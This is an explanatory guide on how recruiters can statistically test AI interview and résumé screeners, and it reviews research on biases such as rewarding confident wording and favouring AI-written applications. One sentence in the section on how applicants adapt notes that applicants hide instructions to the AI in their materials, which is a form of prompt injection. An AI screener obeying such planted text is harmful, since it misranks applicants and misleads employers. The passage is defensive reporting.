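The simplest test is to score the same answer several times, which measures reliability. The numbers in this and the following examples are illustrative. On a scale of 100, the appliance shop's cutoff of 3.5 out of 5 becomes 70. Suppose an applicant's scores average 71 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of passing on any one run is

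P(pass) = Φ((expected score − cutoff) / standard deviation)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, which any spreadsheet can calculate. This applicant's chance of passing is Φ((71 − 70) / 4) = Φ(0.25), or about 60%, so they would be rejected about four times in ten even though their typical score is above the cutoff.

Averaging several runs makes the outcome less random. The standard deviation of an average of m runs is the original one divided by √m, so it falls from 4 to 2 with four runs:

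| Expected score | Chance of passing on one run | Chance with the average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 16% | 2% |
| 69 | 40% | 31% |
| 71 | 60% | 69% |
| 74 | 84% | 98% |
| 76 (Rosa) | 93% | 99.9% |

The same noise also affects rankings. An applicant with an expected score of 69 will outrank one with an expected score of 71 in about 36% of runs.

To estimate the standard deviation, a recruiter could score 20 answers five times each, calculate the variance for each answer, average the 20 variances and take the square root. This estimate is much more dependable than one from ten runs of a single answer. The answers should include some near the cutoff, where noise changes decisions.

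Researchers differ in how many runs they use. Roy and colleagues scored each résumé 20 times, even though they had set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, scored each match between a freelancer's profile and a project three times. Only 2.48% of the matches got different scores, never by more than one point on a ten-point scale, so the noise can be small. But identical scores can also mean that the software saved the first result and returned it again, so the recruiter should ask the vendor whether each run generates a new score.

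Rescoring a transcript measures only the noise in the scoring. If Rosa retook the interview, she might get different follow-up questions or transcription errors, so her total could vary more than rescoring shows.

### The paired test

A paired test shows what one feature is worth. The recruiter takes n answers, writes two versions of each, scores both and subtracts. If d is the difference for one pair, then

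standard error = (standard deviation of d) / √n

95% interval ≈ mean of d ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose the shop tests 60 answers, each in a confident and a hedged version. The confident versions score 4 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10 / √60, or about 1.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The model almost certainly rewards the confident wording, though the reward could be small or fairly large.

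Pairing helps because it compares two versions of the same answer. If the shop had instead compared 60 confident answers with 60 unrelated hedged ones, and scores in each group had a standard deviation of 15, the standard error would have been about 2.7. Differences between the stories would have hidden much of the effect.

The recruiter can also work out in advance how many pairs to write. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size,

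n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of d / effect)²

With a standard deviation of 10, detecting an effect of 2 points takes (2.8 × 10 / 2)² = 196 pairs. The number of pairs quadruples when the effect halves, so an effect of 4 points takes 49 pairs and an effect of 1 point takes 784.

Scoring each version several times reduces the number of pairs a recruiter has to write. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4, noise contributes 2 × 4² = 32 of the total variance of 100. Averaging four runs per version cuts the 32 to 8 and the number of pairs from 196 to about 149. More runs can't reduce it much below 133, because the rest of the variance comes from real differences in how the model responds to different answers.

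For the same reason, many versions of one answer can't replace many different answers. A recruiter who writes 30 hedged versions of Rosa's story will mainly learn how the model treats that story. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and grouped the versions by original application when calculating the uncertainty.

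Gaebler and colleagues also found the same general pattern when they reworded the instructions, left out the written summary that the model normally produced first, and added an explicit reminder about discrimination law. A recruiter usually can't vary a vendor's instructions, but it's reasonable to ask whether the vendor has tested different versions.

### From points to rejections

A four-point difference may decide whether an applicant at 72 passes but have no effect on the result for one at 90. The recruiter should therefore also count the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* counts these cases in 1,000 comparisons of decisions on original and rewritten résumés.

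Suppose that in 14 of the shop's 60 pairs only the confident version passes, and in 3 only the hedged version does. The hedged version then passes 11 fewer times out of 60, a difference of about 18 percentage points. If the wording made no difference, each of the 17 split results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 14 to 3 or more extreme, in either direction, would happen only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation, called a sign test, also works for screeners that return only pass or fail.

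Some splits would occur even without a rewrite. If an answer has a 60% chance of passing, two identical runs will give opposite results 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The recruiter should score the unchanged version twice, count the splits, and compare that count with the number of splits after rewriting.

The test answers should also resemble those of the shop's applicants. If most applicants score between 65 and 75, a small difference in scoring can cause many of them to be rejected. A test with sixty polished answers that score around 90 would not show this.

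### The factorial test

The shop might also want to know whether the model really gives 40% of the weight to solving the problem, 40% to calmness and 20% to clarity. It could check this with separate paired tests, but a factorial test would let it study several features at once using the same answers.

Suppose the recruiter chooses five features with two settings each: a good or poor solution, a calm or irritable response, a clear or muddled explanation, a short or long answer, and confident or hedged wording. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the recruiter writes 32 answers and fits this regression to the scores:

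score = b₀ + b₁ × solution + b₂ × calm + b₃ × clear + b₄ × long + b₅ × hedged + error

Each feature equals 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each b is the number of points associated with that feature. Because every combination of features appears once, the features are uncorrelated, so each b equals the average score of the 16 answers with the feature minus the average of the 16 without it. A recruiter can calculate this in a spreadsheet.

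Before these numbers are compared with the rubric, human readers should rate the answers against it to make sure the good and poor versions are equally far apart on each criterion. Otherwise, if the irritable answer is extremely irritable and the muddled one only slightly muddled, calmness will look important whatever its weight. If the versions differ by two levels on each criterion, the stated weights predict gains of 16 points for the solution, 16 for calmness and 8 for clarity.

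Now suppose the test gives 15, 7 and 14 points, plus 5 for a long answer. The estimated shares of the three official criteria are 42%, 19% and 39%. Calmness has less than half the weight the employer specified, and clarity has nearly twice its specified weight. Length, which isn't in the rubric, counts for almost as much as calmness.

With only 32 answers, these estimates are rough. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 after accounting for the five features, each b has a standard error of 2 × 8 / √32, or about 2.8, so the length effect could still be zero. Using six different customer stories gives 192 answers and cuts the standard error to about 1.2, provided the features have similar effects in all six.

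Hoffmann and colleagues, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They combined features such as skills, experience, daily rate and reputation into 10,800 profiles of software developers, and matched each with 16 project descriptions, which gave a model used by the platform 172,800 combinations to score. A simple weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible statistical model explained 93%. A list of weights therefore described the platform's model well for that task. If the sum had explained only 40%, the list would have left out most of what affected the scores.

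The weights should be in score points per one-unit change in a feature. In *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982), 14 people judged cases in which the features were correlated to different degrees. The raw regression weights stayed about the same, while correlations and standardised weights, which depend on how much each feature varies in the sample, changed. A correlation of 0.6 between clarity and the score may therefore depend as much on the set of answers as on the model.

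A serious weakness of constructed cases is that the results may not hold for real ones. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks*, Fritzsche and Brannick (2002) had 40 recruiters judge either 60 real résumés or profiles listing the same information. The recruiters who saw profiles agreed with each other more, gave more favourable ratings and used the information differently. Their judgements of profiles didn't carry over to résumés. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles were also tidier than most real ones. The answers used to test an interview screener should sound like people talking, with the false starts and side remarks of real transcripts.

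### When one feature changes the effect of another

An average can hide an effect that appears only in certain answers. Suppose hedged wording costs 1 point when Rosa offers the customer a good solution and 7 points when she doesn't. The average is 4, which describes neither case. A regression can capture this by adding an interaction, a term that multiplies the two features:

b₆ × solution × hedged

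In this example, b₆ is 6 points, the difference between the two penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues used interactions to look for bias. They found that some qualifications carried different weights for different groups, even though names barely changed the average score.

In a balanced test, detecting an interaction takes four times as many answers as detecting a single-feature effect of the same size, because its standard error is twice as large. The shop should pick one or two interactions that matter in advance, such as whether hedging hurts an answer more near the cutoff, rather than search through all ten pairs of its five features.

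### The removal test

In the removal test, the recruiter deletes one required qualification at a time from Rosa's answer and checks whether her score falls, as it should. This test needs less judgement about what ought to count, because the employer has already said the qualification is required.

Roy and colleagues ran this test on résumés for 14 jobs. For each job, they wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then chose three of those to remove and three preferred qualifications to add. They made one version for each possible combination of one, two or three removals, and one for each possible combination of one, two or three additions. Including the original, this made 15 versions per job and 210 in total.

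For a screener that gives scores, the effect of removing something is

removal effect = average score of the full answer − average score without the qualification

The recruiter needs to test the decision format that the employer uses. In one example from Roy and colleagues, a model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. But the same model shortlisted the weaker version every time when they asked for a yes-or-no decision. An employer that tested only the scores would have thought the yes-or-no screener was working.

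Castleman and colleagues use a related measure for screeners that compare two applicants. They build pairs in which one résumé has extra relevant qualifications, and calculate

share correct = (pairs in which the screener picks the stronger résumé) / (all unequal pairs)

They call this criterion validity, although it doesn't involve anyone's performance at work. They count picking the weaker résumé separately from declaring a tie, because both applicants can still go to a human after a tie. They also vary the number of qualifications that differ from one to three, because a screener that notices when three are missing may not notice when only one is, and applicants near the cutoff often differ by only one.

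Removing a sentence from an interview answer also shortens it, and if the model rewards length, the score may fall for that reason alone. To measure this effect, the recruiter can make another version without an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If deleting Rosa's offer of a replacement lowers the score by 9 points and deleting a remark about the weather lowers it by 3, the offer itself adds about 6. The recruiter should also check that Rosa doesn't mention the replacement elsewhere.

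### Why past applicants' scores aren't enough

Employers could save work by using real transcripts from last year instead of writing test answers. They could code each transcript for length, hedging and other features, then regress the scores on those features.

But features often occur together in real answers. Suppose the model gives 10 points for offering a solution and nothing for length. If 80% of long answers contain a solution, compared with 40% of short ones, long answers will score (0.80 − 0.40) × 10 = 4 points higher on average. The recruiter might wrongly conclude that the model rewards length. Adding "offered a solution" to the regression would fix this mistake, but features that nobody thought to code may cause similar ones.

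Gaebler and colleagues had the same problem when they compared scores across groups of real applicants. They couldn't tell whether the gaps came from the model or from differences in qualifications. An impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates, can't separate the two either. The researchers isolated the model's response by changing only the names and other signs of race or gender in otherwise identical applications.

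Past scores are still useful for choosing which features to test. If long answers scored 4 points higher last year, for example, length is worth varying in the next paired test. Past data also shows how often each feature occurs and how many applicants score near the cutoff, which constructed answers can't show.

### False alarms and the order of applicants

Testing many features makes a false alarm likely. If a recruiter tests 20 features that have no effect, using the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. One simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests that gives 0.25%, so an effect has to be about three standard errors from zero instead of two. A less technical safeguard is to retest only the surprising features on newly written answers.

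The same caution applies to striking individual cases. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames linked to protected castes and tribes, but they highlighted some pairs of names with very different scores. With 80 named versions of every résumé, some pairs will always have widely different scores.

Screeners that compare applicants need a further check, because a model may favour whoever comes first or last in the text it receives. The recruiter submits each pair in both orders and calculates

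order effect = P(Rosa wins when first) − P(Rosa wins when second)

If she wins 40% of the time when listed first and 70% when listed second, the order effect is −30 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, she wins 55% of the time, only a slight preference for her over Tom. Roy and colleagues found that order could make a weaker résumé win. They tried all 24 orders for groups of four. Ten applicants have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a recruiter would have to test a few dozen random ones instead.

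Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of the résumés so that it wouldn't systematically favour one kind. They also included pairs with equal qualifications. The screener should rate these pairs as ties if that option is available. If it must choose, each type of applicant should win about half the time.

Results from one decision format may not hold for another. When Hoffmann and colleagues switched from scoring profiles one by one to ranking them side by side, skills and demographic characteristics counted for more. A vendor's evidence that its individual scores are fair therefore doesn't show that its ranked lists are.

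### The reference set

Every result so far applies to only one version of the screener. Roy and colleagues warn that a change to the model, its instructions, the decision format or the screening rules can alter behaviour that an employer has already tested. To detect this, the recruiter needs to keep a fixed set of test answers with their scores, called a reference set, and run the answers through the screener again after every such change.

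Fifty test answers might be enough for a small employer. The set should include strong and weak answers, many near the cutoff, some pairs with one confident and one hedged version, and some answers with a required qualification removed. It makes sense to run the set every month because vendors don't always announce changes.

Suppose the shop scores each of the 50 answers five times before and after an update, with the same run-to-run standard deviation of 4. The change in one answer's average has a standard error of 4 × √(2/5), or about 2.5, so a 3-point shift in one answer could easily be chance. The average shift across all 50 answers has a standard error of only about 0.4, so chance alone would rarely produce a 1-point drop in that average.

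The average score can stay the same while individual scores change a lot. If the changes for the 50 answers have a standard deviation of 6 when noise alone would produce 2.5, the update has changed how the model scores particular answers, even if as many scores rose as fell. The recruiter should look at which answers' scores changed and how many crossed the cutoff.

The cutoff may also need to change when the model does. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions on the same résumés, and found it was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An employer that kept a cutoff of 70 when its vendor switched models could unintentionally become much stricter or more lenient. But a match between a model's scores and its decisions doesn't show that either is right. A better cutoff would come from answers that the employer's recruiters have already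 judged good enough or not.

The reference answers should stay private. Castleman and colleagues warn that public test material can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has seen the material before. They generate new résumés from current job advertisements to avoid this. A recruiter can keep the old answers for comparison and add ten new ones each time they run the test.

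### What a recruiter can do without a statistician

In two days, a recruiter with a spreadsheet could score ten stored answers five times each, write 20 pairs of answers with one confident and one hedged version, and delete each required qualification from five good answers. A colleague should read the pairs before the recruiter scores them. The recruiter only needs to calculate averages, standard deviations and square roots, and count how many answers passed.

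Such a test catches large problems. With 20 pairs and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 2.2, so an effect must be about 6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A result close to zero therefore suggests only that the effect probably isn't huge. But if the screener keeps passing answers after the recruiter has removed a required qualification, the recruiter can report that to the vendor without further statistics.

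Having a few recruiters score the same answers is also worthwhile. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest doing this with their profiles. They would tell recruiters that the profiles are artificial but that their ratings will determine which real freelancers the platform recommends to them, so they have a reason to rate honestly. The shop might find that its staff also mark Rosa down for saying "I think". It would then have to decide whether penalizing hedging is justified or is a bias that the staff and the model share.

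### What testing from outside can miss

A test covers only the features the tester varies. Gaebler and colleagues describe a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. A test that changed only the name would correctly show no effect, but the model could still respond to a women's sports team or a historically Black college elsewhere in the application.

Even a feature the recruiter varied may have effects that don't appear in the scores. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looks inside language models for a pattern of activity associated with expertise. When the researchers strengthened or weakened this pattern, hiring rates changed. Internal signals that influence hiring also differed between demographic groups, even where the models' decisions didn't directly show a difference. A test that looks only at scores might miss such a difference on one set of applications,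 but the difference could still affect decisions about another job or after a change in the instructions.

Tests on constructed material may also overstate how well a screener handles real applicants. When Castleman and colleagues repeated their test with real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. Zhao and Wei argue that a test supports claims only about what it tested, whether that is a pair of applicants, a ranked list or a complete hiring process. A recruiter who has tested 60 pairs of answers knows something about how the screener scores similar answers. To learn whether it asks good follow-up questions or rejects people who would have done the job well, the employer needs evidence from full interviews and from rejected applicants.

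## What have tests found that language models reward?

Researchers have run tests like these on many language models, mostly with résumés and sometimes with interview answers. Nearly all the researchers gave a general-purpose model their own instructions rather than testing a commercial screener. Rosa's shop can use the results to decide what to test first, but not to predict how its chatbot will score her.

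### Qualifications

The decision format strongly affects whether an AI screener marks down an applicant who lacks something the job requires. Roy and colleagues ran their removal test on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using résumés for 14 jobs in India. The table gives the share of those jobs in which a model judged the résumé less favourably after the removal, as it should. For yes-or-no decisions, that means the model shortlisted the résumé in fewer of its 20 runs.

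| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | Score out of 100, one removed | Score out of 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Scores fell in nearly every job when three qualifications were missing, but Nemotron's yes-or-no decisions got stricter in only two of 14 jobs. Ratings from 1 to 5 were mostly less sensitive than scores and more sensitive than yes-or-no decisions. DeepSeek's ratings, however, responded to a single missing qualification more often than its scores did (93% against 79%).

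The table counts only whether scores rose or fell, and a lower score doesn't always change the outcome for the applicant. MiniMax kept shortlisting a software engineer whose score had fallen to 59.5. The cutoff that best matched MiniMax's own yes-or-no decisions was 53, which helps explain this. The equivalent cutoff was 56 for Nemotron and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, so a score of 60 is roughly a pass from MiniMax and Nemotron but a fail from DeepSeek and GPT-OSS.

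A model can still overlook missing qualifications when it uses a rubric to mark each one as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably noticed preferred qualifications that the researchers had added to résumés. They were much less reliable at noticing when a required qualification had been removed, with detection rates ranging from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). A recruiter therefore shouldn't treat a tick from MiniMax as proof that the résumé shows the qualification. Perhaps the weaker models inferred the missing skill from the rest of the résumé, as a person might assume that someone with three years of backend work has written some database queries.

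The required qualifications also carried unequal weight. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, some affected the score significantly more than others. For a backend engineer, who builds the parts of a program that users don't see, removing the database language SQL lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS and about 4 with DeepSeek or Nemotron. Removing automated testing raised the score by 2 points with DeepSeek. Roy and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the 2-point rise may be noise, but an employer that considers testing essential would have expected a clear fall.

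When the models compared résumés side by side, the order affected their choices. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second; Nemotron did so 58% more often and DeepSeek 45%. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. With four résumés, the strongest did best when it came last. If a vendor's software lists applicants by surname or time of application, that order could affect who passes the screening.

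### Experience, reputation and price

Removing one qualification at a time doesn't show how a model trades different features off against each other. The factorial test by Hoffmann and colleagues does, for one model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and one kind of material (synthetic freelancer profiles, not interviews). The scores centred on 6.5 out of ten, with a standard deviation of 1.3. These are the changes relative to a profile that matched the project in every respect:

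| Feature of the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No completed projects, ratings or badge | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Wants to work remotely on an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | About 0 |

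Most of this is what a client would want. The penalty for having no reputation is more debatable, because it falls on everyone who is new to the platform. One completed project cut the penalty by about half, to 0.56 points.

The model also gave freelancers lower scores for charging low rates. In one explanation, it wrote that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience". But the profile already stated the freelancer's years of experience, so the model was using price as a second, weaker sign of experience. A freelancer who charges less to win a first client would lose points for it.

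The model weighed qualifications only slightly differently for different groups. An Arabic name lowered a freelancer's score by 0.026 points when everything else matched, while a lack of experience lowered scores by 0.071 points less for freelancers with Arabic names than for others. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong, since 0.071 points is only about 3% of the penalty for inexperience. Differences this small could still change the order of freelancers whose scores are almost tied.

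### Confident wording and length

Kharchenko and colleagues had seven models rate written answers to software-engineering interview questions from 1 to 5. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged one. Each model judged 20 simulated interviews of each kind, with ten questions per interview. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model scored the confident version higher. Only the confident average met the 3.0 threshold that the researchers' software used for advancing an applicant.

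The researchers describe the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but they divided the gap by the hedged average. The drop is about 20% when measured from the confident average. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper reports Phi-4's gap as both 1.03 and 0.53, but only 0.53 fits the overall average.

Some of the gap between confident and hedged answers may come from content rather than tone. When asked how they balance several projects, the confident applicant describes using task management tools and setting clear priorities, while the hedged applicant describes trying to prioritise by urgency and impact. Only the confident answer mentions tools, so a human interviewer might prefer it too. Most of the models tested were small, and the researchers caution that larger commercial models may behave differently.

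Kharchenko and colleagues study hedging partly because women hedge more than men in job interviews. The difference they cite is small, at 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, or about half a hedge in a 300-word answer. A model that penalises hedging is therefore unfair mainly to people who hedge a lot, and most of the resulting differences in scores would be among people of the same gender rather than between men and women.

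Telling the models not to penalise hedging shrank the average gap by only 11%. Adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning brought the reduction to 23%. The researchers report a 66% reduction from retraining, but they could retrain only five of the seven models, and the two left out included the one with the largest gap. Among the five, the gap fell by about 59%. A vendor's assurance that it has "instructed the model to ignore style" is therefore weak evidence without test results.

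The evidence on length is mixed, and most of it comes from outside hiring. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five language models as judges of other models' answers. Three preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every audio model preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equally good.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* studies a system that is closer to an interview screener, because it scores open answers to scenarios designed to test a competency. Padding an answer by restating the scenario or naming the competency didn't raise its score. Repeating text generally lowered the score, which is an improvement on older scoring systems that had rewarded repetition. Off-topic answers often got the lowest possible score. But applicants who talk for longer usually add something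 other than repetition, so a recruiter would need a separate test to see how the screener treats relevant but unnecessary detail.

### Machine-written applications

Many applicants now have a language model write or polish their application, and a screener may reward them for it. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests of two commercial products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group used free trials and job descriptions from its past vacancies for a technologist and a legal officer. In both products, CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than CVs written by people, even though ChatGPT had left a placeholder where the technologist's degree belonged.

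ChatGPT based its CVs on the job description and reused its wording, so the higher scores may reflect keyword matching rather than the machine-written prose itself, as Privacy International acknowledges. Both products also gave different scores to identical CVs. The largest gap on Talenteria, 3.67 points out of ten, exaggerates the difference because it compares the best score for a ChatGPT CV with the worst for a human one.

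This inconsistency is the more important finding for a recruiter. On Talenteria, ten applications with the same CV for the legal officer job scored between 5.5 and 7.23, and the technologist CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3. When the group set a cutoff of 6, Talenteria rejected two technologist applications that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Manatal gave the same ChatGPT CV match scores of both 55% and 78%, although it gave eight of ten identical technologist CVs the same score of 28%.

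Privacy International also tested Talenteria's AI video interviewer in 16 sessions with scripted answers. The same answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0. Some of that range may come from speech recognition or from the interviewer's glitches, such as asking a question twice, but the cause makes little difference to an applicant. Talenteria told the group that it has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring, so the current product may behave differently.

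In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models prefer their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had seven models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human original. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

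Xu and colleagues put the bias at 67% to 82%. These figures are probably differences between two selection rates rather than the share of comparisons a model's own version won. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own résumés to GPT-4o's by 28%, and if that were a share of wins, DeepSeek-V3 would usually have chosen GPT-4o's. Models preferred their own writing to another model's much less consistently, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B showed no steady pattern.

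Applicants competing for the same job may all be using AI. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with cover letters. Eleven models each wrote a letter for each of 500 applicants, and nine of them scored the letters out of ten. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points. When they were also given the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. With the CV included, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. By comparison, when scoring CVs alone, the models rated strong applicants 2.25 points above moderate ones.

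In the worst combination, where strong applicants used a disfavoured model and moderate ones used a favoured model, about 1.8 of every 25 strong applicants lost their place because of which model wrote the letters. Letters from small models that run on a laptop did worst with every scoring model. Choosing the wrong AI tool can therefore hurt an applicant somewhat, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that not using one hurts more. They also found that the bias against human writing fell by 17% to 63% when they told the model to ignore a résumé's origin or combined its vote with those of smaller models.

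### Leniency

Some models recommend nearly everyone. Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, had nine models act as hiring managers and review completed personality questionnaires for software engineers. No model rated any candidate "Not Recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate. The other seven expressed reservations about the candidate whose answers came from the company's answer key.

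This is weak evidence about interviews because the study used only one questionnaire, some of the "candidates" were language models, and Fu and Shi asked each model only once. But it fits Roy and colleagues' yes-or-no results, in which models often kept shortlisting applicants after the evidence of their qualifications was gone.

A model's leniency probably depends more on how it is asked to assess applicants than on any fixed trait of the model. At micro1, for instance, fewer than 5% of the people who finished the AI interview earned a "pass". A fixed rule applied to separate ratings can be strict even if the model would recommend the same applicants when asked for an overall opinion.

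### Names and groups

Studies of how applicants' names affect models' choices have reached opposite conclusions. According to Pagan and colleagues' summary, Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study of résumé screening found that models favoured white- and female-associated names and disadvantaged Black men's names most. The study tested retrieval, in which a model turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. The result is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that scores answers against a rubric.

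In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to call back job applicants. The applicants' profiles came in pairs that were identical except for the name. Each model answered yes or no for 24,024 pairs with one Black-associated and one White-associated name, for entry-level US jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured applicants with Black-associated names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other four showed no clear difference.

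GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train their models reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their study includes only one older model. The newer models also differ a lot from one another. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-associated names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had none. The models saw only the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, which is less information than a real screener would have.

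Roy and colleagues, who found no overall effect of caste-linked surnames in India, conclude that their name tests show little or no bias in any model. But in a separate test in their appendix, which used 400 first names associated with US ethnic groups, 29 comparisons between groups were significant, all of them in Nemotron. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This result is mainly a concern for employers who use Nemotron rather than one of the other three models.

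Studies conflict partly because they ask models for different kinds of decisions. A gap in scores may not change any yes-or-no decision, while a ranking forces the model to put one of two equally qualified people first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and the choice between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the names did.

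The prompt and the country also matter. In an earlier experiment mentioned in the same summary, models wrote hiring emails that favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt. A model that treats names associated with Black and White Americans alike may still respond to caste surnames in India or Arabic names in France, so an employer needs to test the names its own applicants have.

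Small audits can also miss effects that large ones find. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, choosing the White-associated name in 953 of those and the Black-associated name in 443. In an audit of 500 pairs, it would be expected to give different answers in about 29, perhaps favoring the White-associated name in 20 and the Black-associated name in 9. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the audit would probably find no significant bias even though the model is biased.

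Group differences can also enter an interview through things other than names. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models rate anonymised interview transcripts from India and the UK. GPT-4o gave the Indian transcripts significantly lower ratings on hireability and nearly every other measure, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on most of them. According to Roy and colleagues' summary of the study, swapping the names in the Indian transcripts had no significant effect. The gap therefore came from something in the answers themselves. The models may have penalised Indian ways of speaking English, or the Indian applicants may have given weaker answers. Rosa's employer could distinguish these explanations by rewriting the same answers in different styles, but not by deleting names.

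### Accents and transcription errors

An accent can affect a voice interview in two ways, depending on how the screener works. If speech-recognition software transcribes the interview first, the scoring model receives only text, but that text may contain more errors for some speakers than for others. If an audio model processes the recording directly, the accent itself can affect the model's output.

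*VIBE* (2026) tests audio models with real recordings and measures how much their responses vary with the speaker's accent. In a check with 24 speakers from different first-language backgrounds, accents mattered least when the models reviewed job candidates (an average of 1.97 on the study's index) and most when they gave advice (8.25). The lower figure is encouraging for hiring, but it is an average over models that differed considerably, and the index doesn't translate into points on an interview rubric.

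Kharchenko and colleagues tried to imitate an accent in writing by leaving out words such as "the" and "an", as some people do when their first language has no articles. Four of the seven models gave these answers significantly different ratings from the originals. The researchers report no effect sizes, so the differences could be trivial. Dropping articles is also a matter of grammar, so a screener that penalises it may not penalise pronunciation.

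*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* again provides the nearest evidence on transcription errors. Spelling mistakes noticeably affected that system's scores only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. But speech recognition tends to substitute a correctly spelled wrong word, which gives the model less of a clue to what the applicant meant. A recruiter can test for this by collecting real errors from a few recordings, inserting them into good answers, and measuring how much each one lowers the score.

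### How applicants adapt

Applicants guess what screeners reward and change their applications to match. The Greenhouse figures mentioned earlier imply that about a quarter of American job seekers have tried to get past screening software by adding skills or keywords that don't apply to them.

AI can help an individual applicant without improving hiring. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring. But according to Pagan and colleagues, when Wiles and Horton studied a market where both employers and applicants had generative AI, the number of applications rose and the matching didn't improve. Employers can learn much less about an applicant from a well-tailored application now that anyone can produce one in a minute, because the time it used to take was informative.

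The strongest applicants may lose the most. Galdin and Silbert, whose analysis of the marketplace Freelancer.com is described by Pagan and colleagues, found that widespread AI use made written applications so uninformative that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. Some applicants also hide instructions to the AI in their materials. AI screeners are much less likely to follow these when they keep the applicant's text separate from their own instructions.

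The same thing could happen with interview answers. If applicants learn that a chatbot rewards confident wording, they can drop "I think" from their answers without becoming any calmer with customers. They can also rehearse a story about an angry customer, but they will find it harder to prepare for a follow-up question about what the customer said next. Recruiters have another reason to keep adding new answers to the reference set, since a signal that separated good applicants from weak ones last year may now only identify applicants who have learned what the chatbot rewards.

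## Does the score report show what drove the score?

Researchers found the signals in the last section by changing applications and comparing the scores. A recruiter who opens Rosa's score report has only one application and one set of scores, so they have to rely on the reasons given with the scores.

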